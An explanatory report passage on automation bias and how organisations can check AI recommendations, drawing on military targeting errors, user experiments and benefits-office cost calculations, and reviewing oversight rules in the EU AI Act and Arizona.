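The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the intelligence behind the report. None of the accounts includes their reason, but they may have checked because the claim was startling and a raid on a Chinese ship could have had serious consequences. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets and looked routine. If reviewers give extra attention to whatever seems unusual, they will find a larger share of the surprising errors than of the ordinary ones, even when the ordinary ones kill more people.

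The same kind of review would have been less useful at Minab. Officials who examined the ship report could find out that its central claim came from a chatbot, but an officer who traced the Minab target to its source would have found an entry in the official database that seemed to confirm it. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders could all have read that entry carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. Because their errors would have been correlated, requiring another approval would not have helped. Catching the mistake required evidence from outside the database, such as a comparison of old and new satellite images or an internet search.

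Delaying the war by a month would have helped save the school only if somebody had used the time to recheck the site. An analyst had noticed the change more than six years before the point of commitment, but the information never reached anybody who could act on it.

Commanders also had more chances to stop the boarding, because people and aircraft had to travel to the ship and could be called back at almost any point before the first contact. Officials used one of the last of those chances, after the false report had circulated across the military, so the case is weak evidence that review usually works. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had happened before in the intelligence services. Some of them may have led to actions that nobody has traced back to a chatbot.

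A boarding party might still have discovered the mistake by looking in the hold, but by then armed Americans would have been on the deck of a Chinese ship. At Minab, the people already inside the building were the first who could see that it was a school.

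## Measures that catch errors or keep decisions reversible

An organisation can get people to check recommendations more carefully, or it can arrange its decisions so that errors do less damage. Researchers have tested several ways of improving checks, mostly in experiments that took each participant no more than an hour or two. Hardly any trials seem to have tested ways of limiting damage, so the case for these measures is based on arithmetic and past failures.

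### Judging before seeing the advice

A clerk who writes down her own decision before seeing the tool's recommendation can compare the two. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think as they decide.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. The first step made people answer before they saw the suggestion, the second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third hid it until they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, or had no AI.

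| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid just under half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still followed about half of those suggestions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The three steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

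A more recent experiment used a task closer to professional work. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

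When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.91 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). As a hypothetical example, if 40% of those who saw the advice first had got both right, about 56% of those who judged first would have done so.

When the advice was correct, the order made no significant difference, but the estimate was lower for people who judged first (odds ratio 0.82, 0.60 to 1.13). If 80% of the advice-first group had been right, the interval for the judge-first group would run from about 71% to 82%. Judging first could therefore have led to several fewer correct answers in 100, and Yan does not claim that the two orders are equivalent.

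Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found clearer signs that judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion can reduce accuracy. Seventy American physicians worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). The researchers did not plant any errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about the benefits of judging first.

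The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. Physicians who judged the case before consulting the model pasted their answers into the chat, and the transcripts suggested that the model's analysis repeated some of them, although it was instructed to look at the case first. A benefits clerk should therefore record her first judgement where the tool can't read it.

Forcing steps sometimes fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias in psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Some radiologists still want to adopt the idea. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an untested recommendation that readers of breast images examine each image unaided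 and record their impression before seeing the AI's.

### What judging first costs

The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how many correct suggestions people reject when they have to think harder. The forcing steps added about 19 right answers for every 100 wrong suggestions. Since overall accuracy rose by only one point, they must have lost about five right answers for every 100 correct suggestions. (This comes from rounded averages, and the loss could be chance.) If both effects are real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI's error rate is above:

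5 / (19 + 5) = 21%

The benefits tool is wrong on only 5% of files. If forcing had effects of the same size there, the clerks would save 9.5 more valid payments a month but let 47.5 more payments continue that should have stopped, a net increase of 38 mistakes.

It might still be right to accept this, because wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one do different amounts of damage. Before counting the clerks' time, the extra checking is worthwhile if a wrong stop does more than five times as much damage (47.5 / 9.5). If wrongly continuing a payment costs £100, as in the earlier examples, a wrong stop would have to cost more than £500.

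The larger obstacle is the clerks' time, because judging a case before seeing the tool's advice means reading the file, which takes nearly as long as working without the tool. The office would also have to mix the 1,000 files with others, because a clerk who knows that the tool has recommended stopping every payment in her queue knows its advice before she opens a file.

People may also learn to ignore the extra step. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the researcher Riva, who thinks that doctors and lawyers may accept such friction when the stakes are high, but that people doing routine work usually abandon systems that demand more thought. Even if the step is compulsory, a benefits clerk can complete it without thinking by typing the first thing that comes to mind.

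The evidence shows milder dislike than the article suggests. Participants in the meal experiment rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, not a significant difference. They found the system more complex with forcing, and those who liked it less tended to catch more errors. But the session took about 15 minutes, and neither that experiment nor Yan's shows whether a clerk would still be thinking carefully after thousands of files. An office would therefore do better to reserve the step for a few important decisions and keep measuring whether it works.

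### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

A system could tell users which recommendations to doubt, instead of making them think harder about everything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

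The treatment group also saw two "nudges": a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating beside each recommendation. Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the nudges made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores on cases with flawed advice by about 15 points.

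According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it was between that and 100%, and green only at 100%.

Lights like these could make checking much cheaper. Suppose the benefits tool showed a red light on 100 of its 1,000 recommendations, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones. Checking only those 100 files would cost £1,000 and catch 28 errors, or about £36 per error instead of £250. The other 22 errors would get through, 15 of them without a red light.

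But the trial probably made the errors easier for the AI models to spot than they would be in practice. The researchers had altered the advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating a mistake it had not made. When a model gives wrong advice because it misunderstands a disease, it may rate that advice highly, and the other two models may share the misunderstanding. The light could then be orange or even green, and physicians might check less carefully than they would without it. A better test would use mistakes the model made itself. The trial also can't show which nudge helped, because the treatment group saw both.

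Simpler warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) conclude from three experiments set in a medical context that warnings reduce people's tendency to adopt an AI's biases. But the training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce omission errors, and a traffic light can't either, because it appears only beside recommendations the tool has made.

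### When explanations help

An explanation is useful if it makes a recommendation easier to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, so over-reliance is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking. In the paper's five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* summarises, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

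Feeling that a system is transparent can make people rely on it too much. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing a prediction from an AI that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of which features had influenced the prediction. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once across the 12 cars, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

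Matschak and colleagues estimated how participants' sense that the AI was transparent related to these harmful changes. Transparency itself went with fewer of them. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful changes. The three effects add up as follows:

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

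The total is positive, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers overall. This does not establish that transparency caused the mistakes, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not people's feelings about the AI. People may find the AI clear, trust it and follow it because they already like AI. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily occur by chance among 200 people. The result is a good reason not to assume that transparency protects users, but it is weak evidence that explanations harm them.

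Matschak and colleagues also suggest safeguards, which they did not test. One is to ask users to justify accepting an explanation that changed their first judgement. This would reverse the usual office rule that clerks must justify overriding the tool but not agreeing with it.

### Planted errors

Whatever method an office uses, it needs to know whether its reviewers are catching errors. It can test them by adding files with recommendations it knows are wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

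Suppose the benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations a month and its clerks catch 40. Their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The office can't work this out from genuine errors, because it doesn't know how many its clerks missed. But it can use the planted errors to estimate that number:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors caught / share of planted errors caught

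If the clerks catch 24 genuine errors in the same month, there were probably about 30 (24 / 0.8), and about six got through.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment caught most typing mistakes but missed most errors in applying the accounting rules, so an office that planted only typing mistakes would think its reviewers were much better than they are. The office should copy errors it has found in past appeals and audits.

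Checking 50 extra test files costs £500 a month, and somebody has to prepare them. The office should use invented claimants, so that a clerk who misses a planted error doesn't stop a real person's payment. Managers also need to be careful about punishing clerks for misses, because frightened clerks may reject anything that looks odd or put their effort into recognising the fakes.

Planted errors may also give clerks a reason to keep looking when a tool is so accurate that they almost never find a mistake. Automation researchers plant errors in nearly all their experiments, but there seems to be little evidence on how the practice affects people who review AI recommendations for years.

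### Where checking pays

An office that can't check everything should sort its decisions by how much damage an error would do and whether anybody could repair it. Suppose the benefits office divides its 1,000 recommended stops into three groups:

| Claimants | Damage from a wrong stop | Can the office repair it? | What the office does | Cost of checks | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
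| 700 with savings or other income | £100 | Yes | Stops the payment unchecked and repairs errors quickly | £0 | £3,500 |
| 250 who would fall behind with bills | £600 | Partly | Checks once | £2,500 | £1,500 |
| 50 who could lose their homes | £5,000 | No | Checks twice, using different evidence | £1,000 | £500 |

The total cost is £9,000, of which £3,500 is for checks and £5,500 is for the remaining errors. Checking every file once would cost £14,700 in total, and checking none would cost £23,500.

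The third group gets two checks because a wrong stop there does so much damage. The first check is worth its cost when the damage would exceed the usual threshold of £250. Only 1% of stops are still wrong after that check, so a second is worth its cost only when the damage would exceed £1,250 (£10 / (0.01 × 0.8)).

This plan requires 350 checks, which take 117 hours at 20 minutes each. The overworked clerk with 140 hours a month could do all of them. In the remaining 23 hours, she could check about 70 random files from the first group to see whether the tool's error rate had risen.

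The office will put some people in the wrong group. If it places 10 of the 50 most vulnerable claimants among the 700, the expected total cost rises from £9,000 to £11,200. That is still less than the cost of checking everybody, although those 10 people bear most of the increase.

More seriously, the £100 figure for the first group holds only if the office finds and corrects its mistakes. If claimants don't complain, nobody repays them, and their losses keep growing. An office should treat a decision as reversible only if it has a way to discover that the decision was wrong.

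### Holding periods and staged action

A holding period gives the office time to discover errors before a payment stops. Suppose the office writes to each claimant two weeks in advance, at £1 a letter, and 60% of those it has wrongly flagged reply in time with proof. During those two weeks it pays £50 too much to each claimant whose payment it was right to stop. The delay is worthwhile if a wrong stop does more damage than:

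(£1 + 0.95 × £50) / (0.05 × 0.6) ≈ £1,600

On these figures, the office should hold the 50 stops that could lead to people losing their homes, but not the other 950. The hold could replace one of the two checks or be added to both. If it were added to both, it would have fewer errors left to catch.

How an organisation treats people who don't reply matters as much as the length of the delay. MiDAS gave claimants time to answer but treated a failure to reply as fraud. In the benefits office, 40% of the wrongly flagged claimants don't reply in time. The delay protects them only if somebody phones them or looks for other evidence before the payment stops.

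Staged action means starting with a small step that the office can reverse. The office might reduce a £400 payment by £40 in the first month. A claimant who never opened the letter may notice the missing money and call, and the office can easily return the £40. This addresses a weakness of holding periods, which is that many people learn of a mistake only when it affects them. However, the office may lack the legal power to pay only part of a benefit, and losing even £40 matters to some claimants.

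The same approach can work outside benefits decisions. The American forces that set out to board the Chinese ship could turn back until they reached it. A missile strike has no comparable reversible step, so the decision has to be checked earlier.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites research suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the AI's advice before making their own decision. A hospital that requires doctors to make their own judgment first in a routine clinic might therefore be wrong to require it in an emergency.

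An urgent decision often depends on information that somebody could have checked earlier, such as the target records at Minab. An organisation can recheck its old records in quiet periods, starting with those whose errors would do the most harm.

### Source labels and a second source of evidence

A label that stays with a document shows later readers where its claims came from. In the benefits office it could read "possible earnings match, same name, different address, not confirmed with employer". If the housing office copies the entry, it copies the label too. A reviewer who finds the entry in two files can then see that both came from the same data match and count that match once.

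Labelling advice only as "AI-generated" may achieve little, since physicians and cadets followed wrong advice from people about as often as wrong advice from AI. A label is more useful if it includes the evidence for the claim and what nobody has checked. The commanders who read the report on the Chinese ship would have learned more from "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has confirmed this" than from a general warning about AI.

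Labels take little effort to write but are easy to lose, as happened when the intelligence analyst had AI reformat a document. The software therefore has to carry the label automatically into every copy, summary and new version. Even then, readers may stop noticing labels that appear on everything.

A second source can correct an error that careful reading of the first would not reveal. Before accepting a second source, the office should check whether the same mistake could have produced both. Another department's copy of a tax record is unsuitable because it can contain the same error as the original. A payslip from the employer is usually a suitable check on the tax record, unless the employer made a mistake in both. There seem to be no trials that measure how many wrong decisions labels or second sources prevent in organisations that use AI.

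### Appeals that the organisation has to answer

In the Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS cases, people had to disprove a computer's output with records they didn't have. An appeals process can instead require the organisation to show evidence that its decision was right. A benefits office, for example, would have to keep paying a claimant until it had done so, and could no longer rely on the claimant's failure to find an old payslip.

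This costs money because people who are not entitled to benefits can also appeal. Suppose the number of wrongly stopped claimants who appeal rises from five to 30. Another 100 people whose payments should stop also appeal, and each receives an extra £100. The office pays these 100 people £10,000, while 25 more wrongly stopped claimants avoid an average loss of £470, or £11,750 in total. The rule is only just worthwhile if it applies to everybody, but clearly worthwhile for claimants who could lose their homes.

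The office pays the £10,000 and claimants receive most of the benefit, so the office has little reason to adopt such a rule unless the law requires it. Once the rule is in place, however, each badly supported decision costs the office money, so its managers have a reason to improve the evidence before they stop a payment.

Even a fair appeal may help only the person who makes it. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt, for example, helped only the people who had appealed. When an appeal reveals a fault in the tool, the office should therefore search for similar cases and reopen them, whether or not those claimants appealed.

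### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, so the invented tool would probably count as high-risk if the office were in the EU.

Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

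The duty to make people aware of automation bias is one of the weaker parts of Article 14. Warnings have helped in some experiments, but awareness and the power to override are of little use to a clerk who has no time to open the files. The article also sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could follow the wording without knowing whether its oversight works.

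A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. However, two people who compare the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay gives suppliers more time to design and test their oversight measures, but the people these systems affect will wait longer for protection.

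### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

Arizona has a narrower rule, House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

If the allegations against Cigna are true, this rule would forbid what its doctors did. It also puts the checking where errors are likely to do the most harm. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment loses money, but a patient who goes without the treatment may suffer permanent damage.

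The rule will be harder to enforce against a doctor who opens every file, glances at it and agrees with the software. Regulators would need to know how long the reviews took and which records the doctor opened. A more direct test would be to plant denials that independent doctors had judged clearly wrong. If a medical director approved 45 of 50 such denials, the insurer could hardly claim that she was exercising independent judgement.
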